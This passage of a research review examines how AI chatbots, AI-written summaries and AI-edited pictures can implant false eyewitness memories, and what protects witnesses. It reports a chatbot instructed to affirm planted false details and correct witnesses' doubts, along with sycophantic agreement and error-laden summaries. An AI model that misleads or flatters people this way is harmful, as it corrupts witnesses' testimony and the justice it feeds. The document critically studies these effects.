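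The second test also reused the questions from the first, which could have affected all four groups. People might repeat their earlier answers, and someone in the control group might find the tattoo familiar only because the first test had mentioned it. We therefore can't tell how much of the control group's rise came from forgetting the robbery. The result is still relevant to police work, because a witness who gives several statements is in a similar position.

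Chan and colleagues also report that people were more confident in the false memories from the generative chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 3, confidence on the first day averaged 0.48 in the control group, 0.84 in the survey group, 0.81 in the scripted chatbot group and 1.02 in the generative group. All three misled groups were significantly above the control group, but not significantly different from each other. A week later the generative group averaged 1.12, significantly above the control group (0.68) and the scripted chatbot group (0.79), while its lead over the survey group (0.78) just missed significance. Confidence in true memories averaged between 2.0 and 2.3 in every group both times.

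These averages don't show how sure people were of each false detail. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so a group can average 0.48 only if people with no false memories were counted as zeros. Suppose 40% of one group and 80% of another accept at least one false detail, and everyone who does scores 1.2. The groups will average 0.48 and 0.96, although people in the second group are no surer of their false memories than those in the first.

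The researchers also looked for characteristics that made people easier to mislead. Those who knew less about chatbots, knew more about AI in general or took more interest in crime accepted more false details. Age, gender and education, which Chan and colleagues had named in advance as likely influences, made no detectable difference. The opposite results for familiarity with chatbots and familiarity with AI are odd, and the analysis included 16 characteristics, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to identify vulnerable witnesses.

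### An interviewer that confirms the wrong answer

Chan and colleagues wrote the instructions that the generative chatbot followed when commenting on answers. They told it to call an answer consistent with the evidence if the answer was correct or accepted one of the five false details. Otherwise, it was to say that the answer did not fit the evidence or was "not consistent with what most people said". The researchers also had it add supporting details to most of its comments.

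When one participant agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers left the car, the chatbot said this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. This participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

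Human interviewers can have the same effect. Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing witnesses*, showed adults a video, then interviewed them face to face and forced them to make up answers about things that had not happened. The interviewer confirmed some of these answers, for example with "Yes, ______ is the correct answer", and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, people had false memories of some of the events they had knowingly invented. If the interviewer had confirmed an answer, people were more likely to have a false memory of the event, more confident in it and more likely to mention it unprompted. Each person received both kinds of response, so differences between people can't explain the result.

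Chan and colleagues attribute part of their chatbot's influence to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. This fits the exchange about the camera but not the one about the tattoo, where a sycophantic chatbot would have supported the participant's doubts. The chatbot acted more like an officer with a mistake in the case file, praising witnesses who agreed with it and correcting those who didn't. Because it did both, we can't tell how much of the 9.6 points came from praise and how much from correction.

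Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with people. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a study of personal advice found that they were 49% more likely than a human to affirm a user's existing view. In an interview, a chatbot like this would mainly reinforce mistakes the witness had already made. It would add new ones only if it had wrong information or invented something.

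Designers can work against this tendency. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that asks people about their inner experience, and its developers put much of their effort into making it question people and withhold agreement. Chan and colleagues' figures therefore better reflect what a badly instructed chatbot can do than what a typical one will do.

Two later works are consistent with the robbery experiment's findings, although neither is a direct replication. In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), from much the same team, a chatbot mixed false statements with true ones in a conversation. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 people read an article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting.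 Some then discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, while others read an AI-written summary or did neither. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their true memories than people in the honest conditions, a difference that Chan and colleagues did not find. But the participants had read about the events rather than seen them, and they took the test immediately afterwards.

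Rebecca Milne and Brandon May study police interviewing. In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, they write that, in their ongoing research, AI systems that validate and elaborate on a person's account significantly reduce the accuracy of recall and increase errors. They have not yet given figures.

### Compared with human interviewers

None of Chan and colleagues' participants talked to a human interviewer, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a police officer who asks the same questions and makes the same comments. Other researchers have compared AI and human interviewers, but they didn't plant false details.

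In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of an adult and a child playing a game. ChatGPT wrote the questions for 40 of the children, and a researcher read them aloud. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38. ChatGPT and the students received the same written guidance to ask open questions and avoid leading ones.

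ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per interview and the students about 23. The children gave about two false details to ChatGPT and about three to the students, but the number per question did not differ reliably. ChatGPT may therefore have drawn fewer false details only because it asked fewer questions. The children gave about the same number of different correct details to each (8.5 to ChatGPT and 7.5 to the students). ChatGPT did not follow the guidance any better than the students did. Questions that offered a choice of answers or asked for a yes or no, the kind most likely to make a child guess, made up 63% of its questions and 58% of theirs.

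A follow-up, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), compared AI with trained interviewers. When the AI led only the opening conversation, which is meant to put a child at ease, the children later recalled the event more accurately. When it wrote the questions about the event, it used fewer open questions than the trained interviewers. The children gave more correct details per question but made more errors about central details, which are more serious than errors about minor details such as a hoodie. The researchers advise against letting AI conduct such interviews alone. Both studies used cooperative children and invented events, so they tell us little about how AI would do with a frightened child.

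### Chatbots that ask without suggesting

The most encouraging result comes from a chatbot that gave witnesses no information. In England and Wales, police often take a brief initial account at the scene before a longer interview. Dando and Adam, in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), built ChatCharlie to follow the official guidance for these accounts. It asks a fixed series of questions, some open, and stores the typed answers. Unlike Chan and colleagues' generative chatbot, it does not comment on the answers.

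Ninety adults watched a one-minute video of two people robbing a shop. Within ten minutes, 30 of them gave an initial account to ChatCharlie and 30 gave one to a person. The other 30, the control group, gave none. A week later the same interviewer questioned all 90 in person, asking for a free account and then asking follow-up questions.

| Initial account | Correct details | Errors | Invented details | Accuracy |
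|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None (control group) | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

People who had used ChatCharlie recalled almost 50% more correct details than the control group, and about as many as those who had spoken to a person. Dando and Adam write that giving an early account, whether to ChatCharlie or to a person, led people to invent fewer details, but this contradicts their averages, in which the control group invented the fewest. Invented details were rare in all three groups, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

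Unexpectedly, Chan and colleagues' participants who gave their first account to a person were initially more confident than those who used ChatCharlie, but much less confident a week later. ChatCharlie users' confidence stayed about the same. Neither the early nor the later confidence ratings predicted how accurate a person would be.

ChatCharlie probably helps because it prompts witnesses to recall the event early, which a person or a paper form can also do. The experiment included no misleading questions, so it does not show whether giving a chatbot an early account would protect a witness from false details. But together with the robbery experiment, it suggests that a chatbot's questions and responses matter more than whether the interviewer is a chatbot.

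Chatbots can also be instructed to ask neutral questions while responding to what a witness has written. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary version. The other 15 used one with instructions based on a police interviewing guide, so that it would ask what color a vehicle was but not whether it was red. An hour after finishing, both groups got about 24 out of 50 questions right. With so few people, the study could have missed a difference of three questions either way. It also had no group that wrote unaided, so it can't show whether either version helped or harmed memory.

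Some people who used the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed. GPT-4 had not seen the video, so it could only guess or prompt them to think again. A plausible but wrong guess is the kind of false detail that researchers planted on purpose in earlier experiments. A witness alone with a chatbot can elicit misinformation through her own questions, whereas in a police interview the officer decides what to ask.

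### Use by the police

British police forces have so far used AI mostly for tasks other than conducting interviews. In November 2025, two forces in southern England began a trial of a virtual assistant called Bobbi. It answers common non-emergency questions but cannot take crime reports, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). The Police Service of Northern Ireland said in response to a public request for information that it uses AI to transcribe recordings such as interviews (PSNI, 2026). Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested a system that drafts witness statements from interviews with victims of domestic abuse, which raises the separate problem of AI-written accounts.

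The National's *UK police to use chatbots as first line in crime fighting* (2026) reported that the British government planned to spend £115 million on police technology, including chatbots for non-urgent contact, under a national center called Police.AI. Milne and May write that the center opened in June 2026, and that a review of the criminal courts in England and Wales by the judge Brian Leveson had proposed using AI in investigative interviewing. They see possible uses for chatbots in first interviews and for software that suggests open questions to officers during interviews, but argue that police are adopting AI faster than anyone is testing it.

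In the United States, the police software company TRULEO is already selling AI interviews of witnesses. It announced a tool that lets an officer at a car accident direct a witness to a phone line, where an AI system asks questions and turns the answers into a statement. Another tool lets detectives give a neighborhood a phone number that residents can call or text anonymously to tell an AI system what they saw. The system then filters the answers and highlights the most promising leads.

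TRULEO presents its interviews as consistent and free from fatigue and unconscious bias, but consistency is an advantage only if the questions are good. An officer who asks a leading question misleads one witness, but a system with a false detail in its instructions could put that detail to every witness who calls, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. The company offers no evidence about how accurate the statements are and names no police department that uses the interview tool. The one department it names, in Iowa, used a different product to summarize the files of a missing-person case.

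## What happens when a witness reads or views an AI-made account?

A witness can also pick up a false detail from AI-written text or an AI-edited picture. Someone who saw a car accident might read an AI summary of the security-camera footage before giving her statement, or look again at a photo that her phone edited when she took it. The harm depends on how often such accounts are wrong and whether the errors get into what people report. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied both questions in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*.

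### What the AI summaries got wrong

Sim and colleagues used two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car turns at an intersection and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. One clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign, as in the 1978 slides. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarize each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they told the models to write a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, with no speculation or invented facts.

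Each summary contained between 7 and 21 errors, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Khusainov (2026), in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian article on the study, reports that the researchers listed 19 central details beforehand and that the average summary left out about ten of them. Of the summaries, 65% got something central wrong and 60% added things that were not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. In one summary, the pedestrian shifted position but never stepped into the road.

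Two models wrote all twenty summaries from nearly the same clip, following the same instructions. The summaries show that these models reliably missed the main event of this scene, but this does not give an error rate for AI summaries of other videos. Newer models may do much better.

### A false sign in the summary

For the memory experiment, Sim and colleagues recruited US adults online. Participants watched one of the two clips, then returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it and answer 12 two-choice questions, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of the 360 people who began, 331 finished, and the main analysis covers the 328 who passed the attention checks. According to SmarterArticles, 83.6% of those who had read about the right sign chose correctly on that question, compared with 44.8% of those who had read about the wrong one.

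ChatGPT wrote the summaries, but the researchers added the false sign. They edited one of the better summaries so that some people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. This was a sensible design because it kept the misleading and accurate versions nearly identical. It also means the experiment measured the effect of a wrong detail once it is in a summary, not how often the models' own mistakes mislead people.

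The models' most common mistake was leaving things out, but the experiment did not test omissions. A person who reads an account of an accident that leaves out the collision may well notice, and may then distrust the rest. Sim and colleagues' participants read an otherwise good summary with one subtle error, so they had little reason to be suspicious. But O'Donnell and Chan found that even blatant contradictions did not reliably protect people, so a bad summary might still do harm.

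As in the first of the 1978 experiments, there was no control group whose summary left the sign out, so the gap of 39 percentage points overstates the harm. We can estimate how such a group would have done from the same guessing model as before. Suppose that a share *p* of people remember the sign, and that a share *m* of the rest follow whatever the summary told them. The accurate group then scores

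*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*)/2,

and the misled group scores

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)/2.

Accuracy was 83.6% after the accurate summary and 44.8% after the misleading one. If people who remembered the sign answered correctly, and the others either followed the summary or guessed between two answers, the two scores should add up to 100% plus the share who remembered. They add up to 128.4%, so about 28% of people remembered the sign, and about 54% of the others followed the summary. On these assumptions, a control group would have scored about 64%, which means the accurate summary raised accuracy by about 19 points and the misleading one lowered it by the same amount.

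The model assumes that the false sign erased no one's memory of the real one and that people follow true and false details equally often. If some people lost their memory of the real sign, more of the gap is harm. In the second of the 1978 experiments, which had a control group, harm accounted for 20 of the 27 points between the accurate and misled groups. The same split here would put the harm at 29 points, though the 1978 figures come from groups of only 30. The harm is probably substantial either way, but it is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

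SmarterArticles overstates the evidence that people swapped the sign they saw for the one they read about. It points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss and cites people's good memory for the rest of the video. With about 160 people in each group, the margin of error around 44.8% is about 8 points, so the true figure could be 50%. People did answer the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time, and 96.6% knew that the accident happened in daylight, which the summary had not mentioned. But someone can notice that it is daytime without noticing a sign. If the estimate of 28% is about right, most of the people who followed the summary had no memory of the sign to swap.

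### What the timing can show

All the participants received the suggestion a day or two after the event and took the test minutes later. In 1978, the students misled just before a delayed test were the least accurate. The large effect of a false detail is therefore unsurprising, and it should not be taken as typical of AI summaries in general.

Sim and colleagues did not vary the time between the event and the suggestion, so their experiment can't show whether people would have resisted the false sign if they had read the summary an hour after the video. It also can't show how long people remembered the false sign, because nobody took the test again later. People read the summary 48 hours after the video, so the heading "Implanting Misinformation Across 48 Hours" in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) could give the false impression that they held on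 to the false sign for two days.

The combination is still realistic. An officer is in much the same position when he reads an AI summary of a video before writing a report about yesterday's accident, and so is a witness who reads one on the morning she gives a statement. Police departments and companies often defend AI-written drafts by saying that a person checks them, which is known as having a human in the loop. Sim and colleagues object that the draft can distort the memory the person needs to check it. Their participants read a summary and then took a memory test, which is less demanding than correcting a document line by line. In Tousignant and colleagues' experiments, people who read slowly were harder to mislead, but even a slow reader can't correct a detail she has forgotten.

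### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI system had written their summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among people who read about the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who believed an AI system wrote the summary chose correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person did. The researchers also found no significant link between the effect and how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots.

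The 3-point difference could easily be chance. With about 80 people in each group, its margin of error is about 15 points, so the experiment rules out strong protection from the label, though the label may still protect a little.

People consider who supplied a detail when they have a reason to doubt that source. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, describe an older experiment in which a misleading account of a car accident had less influence if it seemed to come from the guilty driver or his lawyer than if it seemed to come from an innocent bystander. The driver has an obvious motive to lie, but a reader told that an AI system wrote a summary has no such motive to suspect and doesn't know what to look for, so she may treat the summary much as she would treat a transcriber's. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*,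 mention another study in which a social robot gave people false information before a recognition test. The robot influenced them about as much as a human did, and they made errors on 77% of the words that it had falsely supplied.

A label that warned of errors or listed details to check might work better than one that only names the author. The experiment did not test such a label.

### Summaries and conversations

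In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the two main ways a chatbot can give someone an account, by writing a summary and by having a conversation. After the 180 participants read articles, the researchers assigned them to five groups of 36, as Hedrih explains. The control group had no contact with AI. The other four groups each got either a summary or a conversation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, in an honest or a misleading version.

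This design includes both comparisons a researcher needs. The control group shows how much people get wrong with no help, and the honest groups show how much an accurate AI account improves their memory. People who used the misleading chatbot formed 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group, and the chatbot misled people more than the misleading summary did. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, both the misleading chatbot and the misleading summary left people with less of the true information and less confidence in it.

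Several things could explain why a conversation misleads more than a summary. A conversation makes people respond to a false point, and Drivdahl and Zaragoza found that thinking about a suggested object makes them more likely to say later that they saw it. A conversation may also repeat a false point, and repetition by itself increases the misinformation effect. If the chatbot repeated its false points more often than the summary did, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the account's form from that of the amount of misinformation in it.

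Both intervals lasted minutes at most. The original was an article, so it and the AI account were both texts on the same subject. Two texts are harder to tell apart in memory than a text and a film, so this experiment may overstate how easily an AI summary contaminates memory of something a person watched.

### Edited photographs and videos

An edited picture can contaminate visual memory more directly, because the person has actually seen the false detail. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people 24 images from news stories, documentaries and daily life, such as wedding photos. After a filler task of a few minutes, a control group of 50 saw the same images again. A second group saw AI-edited versions, which for example added soldiers to a scene or removed visible effects of climate change. A third saw short AI-generated videos based on the original images,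 and a fourth saw AI-generated videos based on the edited ones. All the participants then answered questions about the original images.

The fourth group reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, the largest increase of the three, and was 1.19 times as confident in them. Edits to people produced the most false memories. In the fourth group, 45.3% of what participants reported about these images was false. Edits to the environment produced the largest increase over the control group, with 2.2 times as many false memories. Age made a slight difference, but familiarity with AI filters, skepticism and education made no significant difference.

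These ratios also overstate the harm, because the control group saw each original image twice, and a second look improves memory. No group saw the images only once, as a witness who never looks at an edited photo would. The third group saw AI videos made from unedited photos. Such videos have to invent the movement, so this group can show whether animating a picture adds false memories even when nobody has edited the picture itself.

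Source monitoring works badly for edited pictures because a memory of soldiers in an edited photo contains as much color and shape as a memory of the original. The participant did see soldiers, and she is wrong only about which of two almost identical pictures, shown minutes apart, they were in. We can't assume that a witness would confuse an edited photo with a street where she had stood, because the scene involved sound, movement and her own position in it, and a photo has none of these.

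Older experiments show that altered pictures can affect people's memories of their own lives. In one that Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite, half of the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises in three interviews. The interviewers did a great deal of persuading, and someone had to alter each photo by hand. AI can now do that editing, sometimes without the user asking for it. Phones can combine several shots into one picture and remove people from the background. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a phone that deletes a bystander from a photo of what turns out to be a crime scene, and a witness who later consults the photo and remembers nobody there. They have not tested that case, and a deletion may affect memory differently from an added soldier.

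### Which results can we compare?

It is tempting to rank these experiments by size, but they used different measures and compared their misled groups with different people.

| Experiment | Event-to-suggestion interval | Suggestion-to-test interval | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim and colleagues | 24 to 48 hours | Minutes | Read the correct sign | 44.8% correct against 83.6% |
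| *Slip Through the Chat*, misleading chatbot | Minutes | Almost none | No AI account | 2.92 times the false memories |
| *Synthetic Human Memories*, videos of edited images | Minutes | Apparently minutes | Saw the original images again | 2.05 times the false memories |

The increase that a ratio represents depends on how often the comparison group makes mistakes. If the control group in the image experiment had false memories 10% of the time, 2.05 times as many would be an increase of about 10 percentage points. If the rate were 22%, the increase would be about 23 points.

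In Sim and colleagues' experiment, 55.2% of the people who read about the wrong sign answered incorrectly, 3.4 times the 16.4% among those who read about the right one. In Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment, the generative chatbot's users also gave 3.4 times as many false answers as the control group on the first day. This match isn't meaningful because the difference was 39 percentage points in Sim and colleagues' experiment and 26 in Chan and colleagues', whose control group had received no information at all. If we instead compare Sim and colleagues' misled readers with the control group that the guessing model predicts, which would be wrong 36% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

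Sim and colleagues' experiment is best compared with the first 1978 experiment, because both had people choose between two signs and compared those who had read about the right sign with those who had read about the wrong one. The gap between the groups was 34 points in 1978 and 39 points in 2026. The margins of error are about 13 and 10 points, so there is no sign that an AI-written summary misleads people more or less than a questionnaire does. The equal results for the AI and human labels support the same conclusion.

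### Writing a statement with GPT

Witnesses may also ask for the account themselves. Zhou and colleagues studied how people used GPT to write about a robbery video, starting 15 minutes after they watched it. The study found no difference in accuracy between people using ordinary GPT and people using a version that followed a police interviewing guide. The researchers planted no false details, so the experiment can't measure a misinformation effect.

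People who used the ordinary version of GPT asked it for missing details. Some also had it build on what they already remembered, and others used it as a memory coach. Those who felt they understood the robbery more clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. Among people who used the guided version, feeling clear about the robbery was more closely linked to remembering the facts.

If these patterns hold up, they matter for judging witnesses, because a confident witness would deserve more belief after a neutral interview than after a free conversation with a chatbot. But only 13 people used the ordinary version, and in a group that small a correlation has to exceed about .55 to be distinguishable from chance. The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who understand an event well may recognize that GPT's text is right, or a fluent text may make them feel that they understand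 the event.

People who used the ordinary version also judged the intruder significantly more harshly. Wording could explain this, since a statement polished by GPT may contain stronger words than the witness would have chosen. Loftus and Palmer similarly thought that "smashed" made an accident seem worse. Because nobody wrote a statement unaided, we can't tell whether the ordinary version made people harsher or the guided one made them milder. Most participants used GPT at least once a week, and all were recruited through a university's social network, so older witnesses and people who rarely use chatbots may behave differently.

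### Altered copies of a witness's own statement

Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome is not the one a person chose, suggest that a witness often misses mistakes even in her own statement. In the original experiment, people pointed to the more attractive of two faces, and the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other photo. They often didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they were handed.

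Cochran and colleagues applied this to eyewitness memory in 2016, in two online experiments that Stille and colleagues summarize. In one, people saw slides of a crime, answered questions about it and later saw their own answers again, some of which the researchers had changed. When people answered the questions a second time, their answers shifted only on the changed items. Cochran and colleagues did not check strictly whether people had noticed the changes, so some people whose answers shifted may have noticed the change and decided that the altered answer was right.

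In the other experiment, people picked a suspect from a photo lineup and then saw a record altered to show a different choice. Of those who didn't notice, 54% later changed their choice, and 57% of these picked the suspect in the altered record. So about 31% of the people who missed the change switched to that suspect. Some would have changed their minds anyway, but if the lineup had six photos, people switching at random would have picked that suspect only 20% of the time.

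Stille and colleagues did the same thing face to face. They showed 54 people, mostly students, a four-minute film of a kidnapping. The participants then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as that the older man wore glasses, on a line 96 mm long. While one experimenter kept them occupied, another changed three of each person's answers by replacing the stickers that held the marks with stickers marked 56 mm away on average. For each statement, people whose answer was unchanged served as controls for those whose answer was changed. The experimenter then asked participants to explain their answers, including the changed ones, and gave them a second questionnaire.

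Most participants failed to notice at least some of the changes and defended the altered answers. Most of those who were fooled later reported the altered version of the event, whereas only a small minority of controls changed their answers. The altered details were central, such as whether the younger man held a knife to the woman, and they were introduced right after the film, when people should have been most able to reject them. Stille and colleagues reason that people who don't notice the change lose this protection.

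Part of the difference from the controls comes from how the groups formed. Someone who clearly remembers that there was no knife will object to a record that puts one there, so the people who didn't object were probably those with the weakest memories, while the controls included everyone. A person who has just spent a minute explaining why she saw a knife may also want to be consistent when asked again. When a participant's original answer was wrong, the researchers moved it towards the right one, so following the altered copy sometimes made people more accurate.

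Other attempts found much smaller effects. Stille and colleagues describe a field study in which people accepted 41% of swapped photos of two strangers they had briefly talked to. When the same researchers used filmed crimes, people accepted 6% of the swaps or none. Only two of 37 participants chose a different face the next day, and neither chose the one the researchers had substituted. When researchers altered people's answers about their own past misbehavior, people missed only 10% of the changes. People seem to notice an altered answer more easily when it concerns something they know well.

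These findings matter wherever software drafts a statement for a witness to approve, as in the system Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested. Few sources seem more reliable to a witness than her own earlier words, but software can get those words wrong without inventing anything. Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) reports that Northeastern University researchers found that AI transcripts of police body-camera footage often get the speakers wrong. If an officer asks whether the man had a knife and the transcript attributes the question to the witness, a draft based on it may say that she mentioned the knife herself.

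The choice-blindness experiments did not use AI, and their participants' situation differs from a witness's in ways that could raise or lower the risk. A witness who knows that she must sign a statement may read it more carefully than a student reads a questionnaire. But the statement may be several pages long, and nobody will ask her to explain each line. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, studied safeguards for the related case of AI-written police reports. Witnesses also often reread their statements shortly before they testify, months after the event. By then the original memory is weak and any error in the statement is fresh, as with the false sign in Sim and colleagues' experiment, except that the witness believes the words are her own.

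## What can protect a witness, and what do police and courts require?

Some protections work before a witness encounters a false detail, by recording her own account or warning her that she may be misinformed. Others work afterwards, when an interviewer can still warn her that something she read or heard may be wrong. Police guidance and court rules cover both stages, but most of the new rules about AI apply only after someone has read what the AI system wrote.

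### Recalling the event early

After a serious crime, police may take days to interview every witness. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues therefore designed the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that a witness completes alone soon after the event. As Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, the booklet asks witnesses to picture the scene and how they felt, and to write down everything they remember, however trivial, without guessing. It then asks about the culprit, other people present and any vehicles, and has them sketch the scene. In several experiments, people who completed it recalled more correct details a week or two later than people who had given an ordinary free account or none at all.

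Researchers disagree about whether the booklet also protects against false details. Gabbert and colleagues found that it made people more resistant to false details in a news report and in misleading questions. Two other teams found no protection when the false details came from a conversation between witnesses or from a recorded discussion, but one team had changed the booklet and the other had set a time limit.

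Gomes and colleagues tested 93 Portuguese students, who watched a video of two men hiding a corpse. Half an hour later, a third of them typed their answers to the Self-Administered Interview, a third spoke them, and the rest gave no account. Four days later they all read a mock news report with eight false details. It said, for example, that the corpse was a woman's. After another three days they described the video again. This is one of the few experiments in which both the event-to-suggestion interval and the suggestion-to-test interval lasted for days. The averages per person were:

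| Early account | Correct details a week later | False details from the news report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 0.90 |
| Spoken | 70.2 | 0.55 |
| Typed | 67.1 | 0.58 |

The early account raised the number of correct details by about a third. Gomes and colleagues conclude that it did not make people less susceptible to false details, but their experiment was too small to show that. People who had given an early account reported 0.34 fewer false details on average, with a margin of error of about 0.43 either way, which is compatible with strong protection or none.

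Students got about 77 details right in the early account, and a week later they got, on average, fewer than one of these wrong. But they also repeated 55% of their original errors. An early account preserves a witness's mistakes as well as her correct details, so it matters that nobody has misled her before she gives it.

### When an early test backfires

In 2009 Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich reported that recalling an event can make people more open to false details they meet afterwards. *Telling a good story* describes their design, which adds an early memory test to the usual three phases. People watch an event, some take the early test, which stands in for a police interview, everyone reads an account containing false details, and everyone takes a final test. *Retrieval practice enhances new learning* describes the original experiment, in which people watched a video of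 a terrorist attack and those who took the early test reported more of the false details at the end. Discrepancy detection would predict the opposite, because people who have just recalled an event should be better at noticing that an account contradicts it.

To investigate the reason, Thomas and colleagues (2017) showed 132 students a 42-minute episode of the television series *24*. A third of the students then answered 33 questions about it, such as what the terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant (a hypodermic syringe). The others played Tetris. About 20 minutes after the episode, everyone read a synopsis that got 11 of the 33 details wrong, for instance by replacing the syringe with a chloroform rag. Half of the Tetris players read a version with the sentences containing critical details in red and the details themselves underlined.

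On an immediate final test, students who had taken the early test gave the false answer to 34% of the questions on which the synopsis had misled them, compared with 33% of those who read the highlighted synopsis and 23% of those who read the plain one. The early test had much the same effect as highlighting. It probably showed students which details mattered, so they paid more attention to them in the synopsis and learned the false ones better. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people who had taken a test spent longer on the sentences that contained false details, and the harm disappeared when a second task kept them from doing so.

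This seems to conflict with the wallet-theft experiments, in which slow readers were harder to mislead. Slow reading may help only people who use the time to compare the account with their own memory. Someone who reads slowly to find the answer to a question she has just struggled with may accept the answer she finds.

Thomas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 132 students, this time waiting 48 hours between the suggestions and the final test. The three groups no longer differed reliably in how many false details they reported. Students who had taken the early test answered 60% of all the questions correctly, compared with 46% for those who had only read the plain synopsis. On the immediate test, the early-test group had scored 63% and the other two groups had averaged about 61%. The early test mainly protected students from forgetting over the two days.

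The early test helped students remember details the synopsis had got right or left out, as well as those it had got wrong. So it strengthened memory of the episode in general and did not specifically shield students from false details. The result also counts against the idea that recalling an event leaves the memory open to lasting damage. If it did, students who took the early test should have done worse two days later on the details the synopsis had got wrong.

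The benefit may not last longer than that. In 2011 Chan and Moses Langley found that people who had taken an early test were still more likely to report false details a week later. Thomas and colleagues suggest this happened because Chan and Langley played the account as a recording, so people could not pause over it. But by their own explanation, having less time to study the false details should have reduced the harm.

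*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found no overall effect of testing, but opposite results may have cancelled out, such as harm on an immediate test and benefit two days later. The finding still suggests that when police take early accounts, they risk little harm but also do little to keep out false details.

Taking an early account has other benefits. Witnesses who give one later remember more correct details, as the ChatCharlie experiment also found. The court also gets a record that no later report can alter, including how certain the witness was at the time, when her confidence is most informative. *Telling a good story* mentions that in New York City in 2016, cases took more than 600 days on average to reach a jury.

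### Warnings before and after the false detail

In 1982 Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Loftus told some people that the police cadet who had written an account of a crime was inexperienced. The warning reduced the misinformation effect if people heard it before they read the account, when they could still look for mistakes as they read, but not if they heard it afterwards, according to Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014). Jessica Karanian and colleagues later found that an advance warning also reduces errors when people take repeated tests, according to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020). These findings suggest that police who take an early account should also warn the witness about what they may hear next.

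Police seldom know that a witness is about to read something false, so Blank and Launay concentrated on warnings given just before the memory test. They combined 25 publications and found that these warnings work much better than the 1982 result suggested. Sixteen comparisons allowed them to calculate how accurately people remembered the original details with and without a warning:

| | Misled group | Control group | Gap |
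|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 51.5% | 74.7% | 23.2 points |
| Warning before the test | 63.3% | 71.4% | 8.1 points |

The warning removed about two thirds of the misinformation effect, mostly because misled people answered more accurately. The control group did about 3 points worse with a warning. This could be chance, or warned people may also start to doubt things they really saw. In the 2026 meta-analysis, which covers many more experiments, warnings given after the false detail also significantly reduced the effect.

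A late warning also provides evidence about what happens to the original memory. Because it comes after the person has seen the event and read the false account, it can affect only how she searches her memory and what she decides to report. If the false screwdriver had erased the hammer, a warned person could reject the screwdriver but would have no hammer to report. Misled people without a warning were 23 points less accurate than controls, and the warning recovered about 12 of those points. So roughly half of the loss seems to have come from people who could still retrieve the original detail but reported something else.

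On a standard test with two options, though, someone who learns that the narrative was wrong can choose the hammer by elimination without remembering it. Elimination explains little of the overall result, because only four of the 40 comparisons with a warning used such a test. In about 40% of the comparisons, people had to recall the detail unaided, where elimination does not help, and warnings improved memory for the original details about as much as they did on recognition tests. The 8-point gap that remained after a warning may reflect lost memories, but some people may also have ignored the warning or been unable to tell which details it applied to.

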